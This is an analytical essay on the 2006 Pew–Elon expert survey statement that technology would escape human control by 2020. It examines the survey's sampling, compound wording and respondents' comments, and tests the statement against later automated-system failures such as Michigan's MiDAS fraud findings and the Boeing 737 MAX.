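# The 2006 Pew–Elon Expert Survey on Whether Technology Would Escape Human Control by 2020

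## What the 2006 survey asked and how the answers divided

Between 30 November 2005 and 4 April 2006, the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a nonprofit research group in Washington, and Elon University in North Carolina asked people who built, studied or wrote about the internet whether they agreed with seven short descriptions of the year 2020. The third description, about control over technology, was that by 2020 automated systems would have pushed people out of some important activities, and that the resulting dangers would be discovered too late to undo. Of the 742 respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer.

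Janna Quitney Anderson, who taught communications at Elon, and Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew project, published the results in *The Future of the Internet II* on 24 September 2006. In mid-2001 Rainie had proposed that Elon use speeches, official papers and marketing from the internet's early years to study what people had expected of it, as the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone in a 1983 book. Anderson's team did this in 2003 for the period from 1990 to 1995, when the web and the first browsers appeared, and logged more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people. Pew and Elon then asked many of the same people for new predictions, first in a 2004 survey about the coming decade and again in the survey of 2005–06.

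Pool's telephone men had volunteered predictions in their own words, but the experts in the surveys reacted to predictions that Pew and Elon had written.

### Who answered

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2006) describes how Pew recruited participants. Pew first emailed 550 people it had identified as internet leaders, "both stakeholders and skeptics". The list drew on about 200 figures from the Elon research into early predictions, and on the boards of bodies such as the Internet Society and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Pew also asked the leaders of large technology organisations to pass an open invitation to their members, with a numeric code for each organisation. It then used snowball sampling, letting recipients forward the email to colleagues or send Pew the addresses of people worth asking. Pew found more invitees through its own mailing list.

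People could take the survey without an invitation. An invited person's colleague typed 900 as the code, and anyone without a code typed 999. The survey therefore started from a hand-picked list but ended up close to an open web form. It has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *Survey Finds Benefits, Hurdles in the Internet's Future*, Rainie said the researchers had found their experts by looking into who had commented on the internet many years earlier. That describes the starting list well, but it is less accurate for the final 742 respondents.

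More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and 12% since 1982 or earlier, according to Elon University's results page, *The 2006 Survey*. Roughly a quarter lived outside North America. Asked for their main area of internet interest, 19% chose research scientist; 12% entrepreneur or business leader; 11% technology developer or administrator; 10% author, editor or journalist; 9% futurist or consultant; 8% advocate or activist; 2% legislator or politician; and 1% pioneer. The other 29% chose "other" or left the item blank.

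The list had no category for AI research. Some of the research scientists may well have worked on AI, and so may some members of the Association for Computing Machinery or the engineers' society IEEE, both of which Pew tried to reach. But Pew and Elon sought people who knew networks, internet policy and online society, so the 42% does not measure the views of AI researchers in 2006.

The results describe only the people who answered. They were not randomly selected, so a margin of error "cannot be computed", as Anderson and Rainie repeat under their tables. If Pew had drawn 742 names at random from a complete list of internet experts, and everyone had replied, the usual margin would be about 3.6 percentage points either way, and a 12-point gap would be well outside it. No such list exists. People who took the survey because they worried about the future, or because a friend forwarded the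 link, may differ from people who deleted the email, and there is no way to tell in which direction. Recruiting more people through referrals would not have fixed this. Internet News' *Internet Visionaries* (2006) reported that Rainie called the narrow split on another of the seven scenarios statistically insignificant, but a significance test assumes a random sample, so the term doesn't really apply here.

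Lovink (2006), one of the participants, also objected to the selection. In *Pew*, a note to the nettime mailing list two days after publication, Lovink wrote that Pew had consulted a "narrow group of wasp expertocracy" and so made the outcome predictable. The charge of narrowness is fair, since three quarters of the respondents were in North America, but the claim that the outcome was predictable is harder to believe because Pew itself called the 42% a surprise.

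### One statement, five claims

Two technical terms carry the 2006 statement. Intelligent agents, as the report uses the term, are programs that sense their surroundings, adapt and can learn, though the examples in use at the time were modest: software that sorted a person's email, say, or found products for online shoppers. Distributed control means running something like a power grid through many linked automatic controllers instead of one central operator. The statement predicted that these two things would together bring about the following by 2020:

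1. People have no direct input any more into some key activities, with surveillance, security and tracking systems as the examples.
2. Technology "beyond our control" therefore creates dangers and dependencies.
3. People fail to recognise those dangers and dependencies in time.
4. Once people do recognise them, they are "impossible to reverse".
5. Change keeps accelerating along a "J-curve", an image taken from the upstroke of the letter J.

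The statement's claims differ a good deal in strength. Two or three automated systems might be enough to satisfy "some key activities", while "impossible to reverse" is very hard to satisfy. The loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or reverse what a technology does, applies to particular systems rather than to technology as a whole.

The scenario also does not contain the phrase "out of the loop", which describes people who no longer take part in a system's decisions as they are made. The phrase comes from Elon University's press release, *The Future of the Internet II*, which listed "Will autonomous machines leave people out of the loop?" among the questions implicit in the scenarios. That question fairly summarizes the removal of direct human input, but it leaves out the dangers, their late discovery and their irreversibility.

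An item like this joins several claims, so one answer cannot show which of them the respondent accepts. Anderson and Rainie did this deliberately. They drew on the 2004 answers and on forecasts by bodies such as the US National Intelligence Council and the Institute for the Future, put several ideas into each scenario, and worded the scenarios to provoke. They report that many people accepted one part of a scenario and rejected another, then settled on a qualified "agree" or "disagree". Among the anonymous answers that Elon University posted, one person objected only to the irreversibility, while another agreed provided the statement meant only one or more significant accidents. These two people could hold nearly the same view of the future and still be counted on opposite sides.

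Before respondents reached the statement, the questionnaire's opening page briefly previewed all seven scenarios and summed up this one as humans having "lost control of many aspects" of technology. This summary is broader than the statement, which refers only to "some key activities". It is also milder, because it omits the claim that the dangers would be recognized too late to reverse. A respondent who read quickly could have answered the summary instead of the statement. The heading, "Autonomous technology is a problem", was also leading, and a couple of the anonymous respondents objected to the word "problem".

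### The count

In heads, the result comes to about 310 people who agreed, 400 who disagreed and 30 who skipped the item. Among those who did answer, the split was 44% to 56%. The figures for all seven scenarios look like this:

| Scenario for 2020, in brief | Agree | Disagree | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap, seamless network reaches everyone | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| English displaces some other languages | 42% | 57% | 1% |
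| Autonomous technology is a problem (the 2006 statement) | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Greater transparency improves the world despite lost privacy | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Virtual reality raises productivity but causes addiction | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| Free flow of information dissolves national boundaries | 52% | 44% | 5% |
| Some people who reject technology commit terror acts | 58% | 35% | 7% |

The 2006 statement tied with the one about English for the least agreement of the seven. More notably, agreement stayed between 42% and 58% for all seven, even though their topics have little in common. In the Network World column *What the Internet is and what some thought it would be*, Bradner (2006) judged the splits too weak to support much of a conclusion. Elon University took the close splits as a sign that the complexity of the issues makes the future hard to predict.

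A less flattering explanation is that the format pulled answers toward the middle. In the scenario about boundaries, the flow of information would "completely blur" national borders by 2020, and city-states and corporate groupings would take their place. Of the respondents, 52% agreed. Many of them probably did so because they saw things moving that way, since it is hard to believe that half expected the nation-state to be gone in fifteen years. If they read that scenario loosely, they may have read the one about autonomous technology loosely too, in which case some unknown part of the 42% endorsed a trend and not the outcome as written.

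The 42% agreement does not mean that respondents gave the statement a 42% chance of being true, even if each of them agreed exactly when it seemed more likely than not. Under that rule, agreement would go from zero to 100% if all 742 respondents raised their estimate from 45% to 55%. The actual split among those who answered, 44% to 56%, fits an average probability anywhere from about 22% (if those who agreed were barely over even odds and those who disagreed were at zero) to about 72% (if those who agreed were certain and those who disagreed were barely under even odds). The survey did not collect the probabilities that would narrow this range, although one respondent, Arent Greve of the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration, volunteered a figure of about 30%.

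The compound wording pushes the same way. Imagine someone who finds each of the five claims quite likely and gives each an 80% chance. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. This person accepts every part of the statement and should still reject the whole. To reach even odds on the whole, each claim would need about 87%.

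The five claims are surely not independent, though. Dangers that arise where nobody is watching are more likely to go unnoticed, and dangers that go unnoticed for years are harder to reverse. The chance that all five claims are true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one given that all the earlier ones are true. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the others rises to 95% given the earlier ones, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%, and the same person should now agree. If the five are either all true or all false, the total is 80%. If they tended to exclude one another, it could be as low as zero. So even for someone whose opinion of each claim never changes, the right answer depends on how the claims are related, which the survey could not measure.

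### What Pew, Elon and the press made of it

Neither institution's publicity reported the count accurately. Pew Research Center's press release, *The Future of the Internet*, said that a majority expected humans to stay in charge of technology. That majority was the 54% of respondents who had declined to endorse a much longer statement, and none of them had agreed to the one Pew reported. A few lines later, the release called the 42% who were pessimistic about human control a "significant majority", although they were a minority, and listed the size of this group among the survey's major surprises.

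Near the top of its release, Elon University listed machines operating "beyond human control" among the themes of the predictions. But further down it reported that 54% had said autonomous technology would not escape control by 2020, "and it does not raise concern". The survey had not asked about concern. Someone who expected automated systems to cause serious harm by 2020, but harm that people could notice and repair, should have disagreed with the statement and would still have had good reason to worry. Elon did add that many respondents feared the people who wield the technology.

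Reporters mostly focused on livelier findings than the control question. Elon University listed nearly 40 outlets that covered the report. The Taipei Times (2006) opened with an underclass of internet "refuseniks" who might be planning terror attacks, and did not mention the control question. The BBC's story, as extracted in CounterVortex's *Armed Luddite resistance to Internet foreseen*, began with the cheap global network and moved on to violent Luddites. Internet News was an exception, reporting that the experts were split on whether technology would escape human control and quoting Rainie on the "very split verdict".

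Burningbird's blog post *Fear no tech* was blunter. It dismissed the survey as packaged scenarios with built-in assumptions, put to hand-picked respondents, and called it "flawed, almost beyond belief". The criticism of the scenarios is right, and Anderson and Rainie had conceded it in their introduction, but the survey form was more open by the end than the criticism of the respondents suggests. Internet News reported that Rainie answered doubts about the numbers by saying the study was meant to "stimulate conversation, not end conversation". That is a reasonable defence of the box under each scenario, where hundreds of people explained their answers, but a weaker one of putting the percentages at the top of a press release.

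## What respondents wrote in support of their answers

Elon University called respondents' written comments on the scenarios the study's most valuable result, and that seems right for the 2006 statement.

The comments are good evidence of the reasons people had, but they can't reliably show how common each reason was. Anderson and Rainie let respondents decide answer by answer whether to sign, and printed just over 40 signed comments on the 2006 statement, some of them shortened. Elon University's page of anonymous comments is also an edited selection ("some – not all"), and it doesn't show which box each writer ticked. It also prints one comment twice. A tally would therefore reflect the editing as well as the respondents' opinions.

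The comment that technology is never outside human control, depending on what you mean by control, appears twice. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word. Some respondents meant the ability to switch a system off, others meant the ability to predict what it would do, and others asked whose control it was.

### Why many expected people to stay in control

Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that until a computer can prevent anyone from pulling its power plug, "it will never be completely out of control". David Clark of MIT, an internet pioneer, expected automated control to be everywhere and sometimes a nuisance, but thought society would keep its ability to regulate it. Clark's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on someone being there to unplug the computer.

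A system can be easy to unplug but very hard to do without. Gwynne Kostin, who directed web communications at the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled that someone had suggested a data standard for emergency deployments during Hurricane Katrina, when there was no electricity or internet access and the equipment was swamped. The storm had in effect pulled the plug, but this gave nobody more control. Kostin concluded that non-technical backups would matter more and more, "even as we keep forgetting about them". Alejandro Pisanty of ICANN joked that engineers had better put hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes and simple overrides into cars. Anderson and Rainie placed the joke among the most dismissive reactions, but people would need backups like these before they could pull the plug safely.

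Some software can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. One anonymous respondent noted that people had created some worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, by mistake. Another thought an automated process released on the network could easily escape its creator's control. Baker's argument works for a single machine, but the 2006 statement was about control spread over many linked machines.

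Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research wrote that no technical change is irreversible as long as people hold "weapon-backed" power, such as the police, although the reversal might take the form of a socioeconomic collapse. If a collapse counts as reversal, almost nothing is irreversible, and the survey's statement is false more or less by definition. Jim Archuleta, a senior manager at the networking company Ciena, meant reversal in the ordinary sense and expected it to be nearly impossible in some cases. Police power is also weakest as a safeguard against surveillance, one of the statement's examples, because the police are among its main users and may not want to undo it. One anonymous writer expected pervasive monitoring to turn free citizens into "mere subjects" and doubted that anyone could reverse the trend.

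Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University argued from history that heavy automation, such as that of telephone operators, had not led to "dangers and dependencies". Thomas Narten of IBM, also a sceptic, disagreed. He doubted that anyone could completely automate the activities in the statement, but thought that any new technology brings new dangers and dependencies. Paul Craven of the US Department of Labor drew the opposite lesson from history to Kraut's, that "we do not control technology as much as we think we do".

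The telephone exchange is also a rather convenient example, because it connects a call that a person has chosen to make, whereas a tracking system may help decide whom to stop or investigate. In Elon University's selection, one person described how hard it was for people on a watch list to prove they did not belong there. Another, a former federal employee, wrote that a sister's official birthday had become 31 June after two government agencies matched their records.

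Seth Finkelstein, a programmer and anti-censorship activist, called the scenario "the AI bogeyman", which is "always around 20 years away, whatever the year". There was plenty to support this criticism in 2006. Anderson and Rainie mentioned a British Telecom futurologist, Ian Pearson, who expected fully conscious robots with superhuman intelligence by 2020. But a string of premature forecasts is evidence about timing and does not show that such AI will never arrive. The 2006 statement also did not require AI of that kind. One anonymous respondent thought "stupid agents" more likely than intelligent ones, and expected governments to "cheerfully assign them responsibilities" in surveillance and security. This is the best answer to Finkelstein among the comments, because even a system that isn't clever can do harm if somebody has put it in charge.

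Sean Mead, an internet consultant, accepted that autonomous technology would cause problems, but compared them to germs that provoke an immune response, because the first damage would lead people to install safeguards against lasting damage. Several others had similar views. Michael Reilly of the firm Globalwriters expected monitoring to become a big business, with "self-healing" networks that sound an alarm when something exceeds its limits. Marilyn Cade, a technology consultant, believed the scenario had already begun and hoped that industry and governments could correct it together. Kerry Kelley of Snapnames.com found the survey question reassuring because it showed that people were on their guard.

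Mead's comparison to an immune system directly counters the claim that people would recognise the dangers too late, and it is probably the best argument against the statement. But an immune system responds only to what it detects, so the comparison suits a crash or a blackout, which everyone notices, better than a dependency that builds up while everything seems to work. An anonymous respondent expected the wider public to recognise such trends only when they had become very difficult to rein in. Another predicted a recovery, though a much harder one than Mead's, with data disasters followed by a public outcry, laws that politicians would cripple, and finally repairs "at great cost".

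### Why others expected control to slip

Robert Shaw, who advised the International Telecommunication Union on internet policy, wrote that even in the "primitive networks" of 2006, people poorly understood how a failure could multiply. He added that the science of such dependencies was growing more slowly than the desire to build the systems. His argument does not depend on machines becoming intelligent.

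The writer Howard Rheingold gave the power grid as an example. He wrote that sections of grids periodically failed because grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times, and he expected computer-controlled processes to be far more complex and interconnected 15 years later. Automatic face recognition and personal data mining were both in their infancy, and surveillance cameras were not yet all digital or linked.

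But a failed grid can be repaired, so Rheingold's example shows a temporary loss of control rather than an irreversible danger. Rheingold and Baker could both have been right, since Rheingold was writing about predicting a system and Baker about stopping it.

Several anonymous respondents also expected automated systems to be unreliable, but concluded that they would make so many mistakes that people would have to stay involved. One thought humans would keep themselves involved either on purpose or "inadvertently by creating flawed technology". This argument has some merit, but it holds only if somebody notices the flaws and has the authority to step in. Archuleta expected automated rules to miss exceptions and outliers, with some life-threatening results.

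Elle Tracy, president of the consultancy The Results Group, said she could agree with the statement only because of what she had seen inside the technology industry. She wrote that programmers were so proud of their code that real-world checks came second, and that there was a danger of an "out-of-control situation" until testing, bug fixing and advice from subject experts counted for more than pure programming skill. Kelley had the opposite impression of insiders, and credited the people who create technical standards with "healthy paranoia". The two views can be reconciled, because a carefully written standard does not guarantee that anyone has tested the product. An anonymous respondent held both views, writing that every developer knows systems need fail-safes, but that programmers cannot resist adding back doors and no system is secure.

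Henry Potts of University College London was thinking of stock market traders rather than robots that look like Arnold Schwarzenegger. The traders' standard decision-making software had already had effects that nobody planned or wanted. If many traders use similar software, it can lead them all to sell at the same moment, and prices may plunge even though every copy is working as intended. This is the most useful example on the "agree" side because it shows how distributed control can go wrong even when no machine rebels or malfunctions.

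One of the anonymous writers also cited automated trading, along with medical systems that had given lethal doses until someone discovered the problem. But this writer called the loss of control temporary and expected the situation in 2020 to be "no more dire than it is now". The two respondents agreed about the events but disagreed about whether repairs would keep up as such systems spread, which examples from 2006 could not show.

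Marc Rotenberg, who directed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the scenario the greatest challenge of the early 21st century. He wrote, "We are constructing architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control." "We" could mean the people who build the systems, in which case nobody would control the surveillance, much as in the 2006 statement. It could also mean citizens, who would face a political problem if officials or companies kept control. Amos Davidowitz of the Institute of World Affairs clearly had people in mind, and expected the main problem to come from providers and data-mining software with "malignant intent". Contrary to both, one anonymous respondent argued that people would be unwilling to take human thinking out of monitoring human behaviour, which is notoriously hard to reduce to algorithms.

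### Control given away, or held by a few

Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, thought that human beings always have control "but they often choose to give it up". Estabrook's example was the airline agent who refuses a request because the computer won't allow it. Somebody chose to program the computer that way and to limit what the agent could override. The example is also a good reply to Baker, because even though a plug exists, the agent isn't allowed to pull it.

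David Weinberger of Harvard's Berkman Center saw the same thing in digital rights management, software that restricts what people can do with the films or music they have bought. Weinberger wrote that algorithms were replacing human judgment and that they inevitably favoured restriction. Robin Lane, a philosopher in Brazil, attributed it to convenience, saying that people want to be rid of tedious work and become dependent as a result.

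Many anonymous respondents expected humans to keep control of technology but worried about which humans would have it. One foresaw "a relatively closed oligarchy". Another blamed "faceless human overseers who are not held accountable" and cited the US government's surveillance scandal of the time. A third believed that the powerful were building choke points into the systems where most people would not see them. Clark's assurance that society will be able to regulate technology offers these respondents little comfort, since they distrusted the people who would do the regulating.

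None of the survey's answer options fit respondents' views well, because "technology beyond our control" is true if "our" means most people but false if it means anyone at all. One respondent made this distinction, agreeing on the condition that the phrase meant beyond the control of most individuals.

Ted Coopman, a social scientist at the University of Washington, expected power to spread instead. He wrote that autonomous technology would let almost anyone "project power with little or no cost", and that governments would find it harder to protect established companies and institutions. Rob Atkinson, who led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, welcomed autonomous technology. He wrote that the more autonomous agents and the steeper the J-curve, the better, because automation would raise living standards and free people from drudgery. In his published comment, Atkinson explains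 why he wants automation but does not mention its dangers or argue that it is safe.

### Similar views, different answers

Estabrook added, "I could also say I agree", because people seemed willing to hand control to dangerous systems. Estabrook had presumably answered "disagree", but the same reasoning would have supported either answer.

Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, agreed that surveillance, security and tracking would be almost completely automated, and expected unintended consequences that might kill people. But he did not believe these would be impossible to reverse, which was a central part of the statement, and he hoped for something like Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Mark Gaved of the Open University was arguably less pessimistic, writing, "I agree, but this is not a doomsday scenario."

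The same thing happens throughout the anonymous page. At least ten writers objected mainly to the idea that the dangers would be "impossible" to reverse, and roughly as many objected mainly to the date. One agreed "in a general sense" but thought the problem was 40 to 50 years off, which on a strict reading means disagreeing. Others wrote that it was already happening, but even this did not determine whether a respondent agreed. One person disagreed partly because some people already considered autonomous technology and the "de-skilling" of humans a problem, which makes sense if recognising a danger early means people may still be in time to reverse it.

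Anderson and Rainie reported that responses differed by profession. Many engineers and computer scientists disagreed with the scenario, while many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers found some of the points worth serious discussion. The chapter gives no figures for this, and the two responses are compatible, since a sociologist could take the concern seriously and still tick "disagree".

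Rainie told Internet News that some of the most pessimistic respondents were among the most accomplished technologists. Most engineers could still have been relaxed, but his remark makes the divide less clear-cut. Oddly, the article's example was Anthony Rutkowski of the internet company VeriSign, who had called it "fairly clueless" to describe autonomous technology as a problem.

### Forecasts that can be checked

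Few respondents mentioned the singularity, the idea that strong AI or enhanced human intelligence will change the world beyond our ability to understand or predict it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it would happen in 2045. According to Anderson and Rainie, most of those who brought it up expected it long after 2020, if at all. Jeffrey Branzburg, an educational consultant, accepted Kurzweil's J-curve of accelerating change but trusted people to resist anything that gained too much control.

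Other comments included dates or numbers. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight predictions from the survey series but not the one about control, so it did not grade these forecasts.

Michael Dahan, a professor at Sapir Academic College in Israel, wrote that before 2020 every newborn in industrialised countries would have an implanted chip that could be used for tracking. His forecast was the easiest to grade because it was so specific, and it did not come true.

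Simon Woodside, who ran the software company Semacode, predicted that "true AI" was 50 to 100 years away, which would be between 2056 and 2106. This forecast is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for true AI. Woodside also claimed that autonomous systems would not become a serious problem until they were conscious, but the lethal medical systems were already evidence against this in 2006.

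Paul Saffo, director of the Institute for the Future, feared that "sometime after 2020" machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and treat people as pets. He gave no end date, so the forecast can never be proven wrong. The press release for Anderson and Rainie's report included quotes from Saffo and Dahan among the most provocative visions, with a warning that these were not majority views.

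Arent Greve estimated a chance of about 30% that systems bad enough to cause injustice would develop, only some of them irreversible, which is a milder outcome than the one in the 2006 statement. Such an estimate can be scored, although a single outcome cannot prove a probability right or wrong. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. Greve would score 0.3² = 0.09 if no such systems developed and 0.7² = 0.49 if they did, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Anyone scoring the estimate would first have to decide how much injustice counts.

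One anonymous respondent expected a major banking system to collapse by 2020. Another thought 2050 was a more likely date for the scenario as a whole. A third wrote that autonomous technology would become a problem around 2030.

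## What had happened by 2020

By the end of 2020, Michael Dahan's forecast of a chip in every newborn had not come true. Tracking did spread, but mostly through phones that people had bought for themselves. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple gave health authorities software for building contact-tracing phone apps, as Vogels and colleagues noted in their 2020 review of the survey series.

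The 2006 statement is much harder to grade. Anderson and Rainie set no threshold for "key activities" or for technology "beyond our control". Read literally, the statement requires automation to have cut people out of key activities by 2020, but the dangers that follow could come later. It also concerns dangers that nobody recognises in time. Nobody could have counted such a danger in 2020, so a lack of known dangers at the end of that year would be about as consistent with the statement being true as with it being false.

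It is still possible to set a reasonable test for each of the five claims:

1. People have no direct input if a system routinely makes and carries out decisions that matter before anyone looks at the individual case.
2. Technology is beyond control if people try to stop or correct it and can't do so before it causes serious harm.
3. Recognition comes too late if those with the power to act understand the problem only after the serious harm.
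4. A danger or dependency is impossible to reverse if no effort that a government or company could realistically make would end it.
5. Change follows a J-curve if some measure, chosen in advance, grows faster and faster throughout the period.

The third test is lenient because, in the statement, people notice the dangers only when they can no longer be reversed. A single system also has to pass all of the first four tests, because the statement describes the dangers as a result of cutting people out. An unsupervised system in one place and an unrelated irreversible danger in another would not count.

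Nobody can run the fifth test, because the statement doesn't specify what is supposed to accelerate. The experts whom Pew and Elon interviewed again in 2020 disagreed about the pace of change. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology's effects on the mind, found the speed of social change from smartphones "stunning", while Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council was surprised at how slowly organisations had changed.

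### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to manage benefits and look for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020).

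MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. By default, it treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, as having committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that the error was unintentional. The software could not determine whether an error was intentional, although fraud requires intent.

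MiDAS then billed the claimant for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

In the system's records, the word "batch" marked a step that the software had taken by itself. A staff member had apparently opened the three fraud cases against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the steps that decided and closed them were marked "batch". Those steps took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless attributed the findings to a human examiner.

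People had designed all of this. The agency wrote the decision rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but under that proposal examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. Staff could carry out every step except creating the questionnaire, but when they decided a case they used the same rules as the software, so they were unlikely to catch a mistake in those rules.

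The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the state's own review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator.

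Human investigators may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases could also have differed from the start. Even so, 44% is very high for a process that involves a person. The often-quoted 93% error rate, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier check of only some of the cases. Claimants could still owe money after a reversal, since most of them had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

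The agency's leadership took 22 months to recognize the problem. In its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the district court recounted that the director had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that his earlier advice against the decision rules "went unheeded". In September the US Department of Labor told the director that an automated system may not decide fraud. The director replied that the regulations contained no such limit, even though the feature was already off.

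The state went on taking money from Mendyk for almost a year after the system was switched off, until July 2016, because the old findings still stood. Mendyk admitted misreporting wages but said it was a mistake. The state eventually agreed to suspend collections, began refunding more than $20.8 million, and passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer. But refunds years later could not undo the home foreclosures and car repossessions reported by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

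The claimants could formally bring a human being into the decision by appealing. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, as published by FindLaw, that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. But the district court had found that many claimants learned of the findings only after the deadline, so the right to appeal gave them little control over the system.

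### Four other failures

The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is close to what Henry Potts had feared from traders' software. In a joint report that September, US market regulators traced it to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

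The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No person could have reacted so quickly and precisely, but people had installed the safeguard beforehand. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Investors who had sold at a smaller discount kept their losses. Regulators took almost five months to explain the crash, although it was obvious within minutes.

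The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was deliberate. In October 2020 the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included it. The attackers hid a program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program then spread by itself between computers, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and scrambled data that victims could not recover by paying. Three victims together lost nearly $1 billion, and one of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, was without critical systems for about a week.

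Pulling the power plug, the safeguard Fred Baker had cited, had mixed results in this attack. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, staff at the shipping company Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network, which was far too slow. But a power cut in Ghana had by chance taken one of the company's servers offline before the attack, and Maersk used that server's copy of essential network data to rebuild. Companies could restore their systems at great cost, although the attackers could not recall the program.

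The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. When a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots tried to counter the software without knowing what it was, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. A crew on the same aircraft the day before had saved their flight by switching off the electric motor the software used.

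After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cut-out switches, but at high speed they could not then move the controls by hand, and another 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The US House transportation committee's report of September 2020 showed that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 about the danger of a single failed sensor. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, with software that compared two sensors and that pilots could always overpower.

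The second crash happened after people had recognised the danger but misjudged how urgent it was. The 2006 statement doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera with Williams's driving-licence photo. The report included a warning that the match was not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked out Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours. By his account, an officer who compared his face with the image conceded that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later and apologised that June, when it became public.

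Williams's case was the closest of the five to the statement's examples of surveillance and security, but people took part at every stage. They deferred to the software, much as Leigh Estabrook's airline agent did.

| Case | Did software act without human review? | Could people stop it in time? | How long until those in charge recognised the problem? | What was beyond repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
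| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | Only through a safeguard set up in advance | Minutes | Some investors' losses |
| Michigan, 2013–15 | Yes, in tens of thousands of cases | Yes, but they didn't | 22 months | Lost homes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, once released | Not on the worst-hit networks | Hours | Some data |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes, though pilots could counteract it | Not on two flights | Days after the first crash, but they acted fully only after the second | 346 lives |
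| Robert Williams, 2020 | No | Yes | About a day for the police, two weeks for prosecutors | 30 hours in custody |

### Irreversible harm and unstoppable systems

The deaths on the 737 MAX were irreversible, but the software could be stopped. Regulators grounded every aircraft, and Boeing rewrote the code. By contrast, nobody could recall NotPetya, but most of the damage was financial and companies could rebuild.

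The 2006 statement requires the dangers and dependencies to be irreversible. If irreversible harm to people were enough, any fatal accident with a machine would qualify, such as a boiler explosion in 1850, and the statement would have been true long before 2006. None of the five cases passes the fourth test on the stricter reading.

These cases don't settle the question, because they were chosen for being famous failures. They don't establish how often automated systems go wrong, since nobody has counted the systems that worked. Michigan's 85% covers one type of decision in one agency. The selection also favours the sceptics in one respect, because it includes only problems that somebody recognised and so leaves out any danger that people had still not noticed.

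### The organisers look back

Pew and Elon published their own review in late December 2020. It does not cover the 2006 statement, although the introduction to the PDF version mentions that the 2005–06 survey had asked "whether humans could control technology development". The web version, Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), omits this mention. David Clark, who had been confident in 2006 that society would keep control, was among the nine experts interviewed again, but his interview was about the English language.

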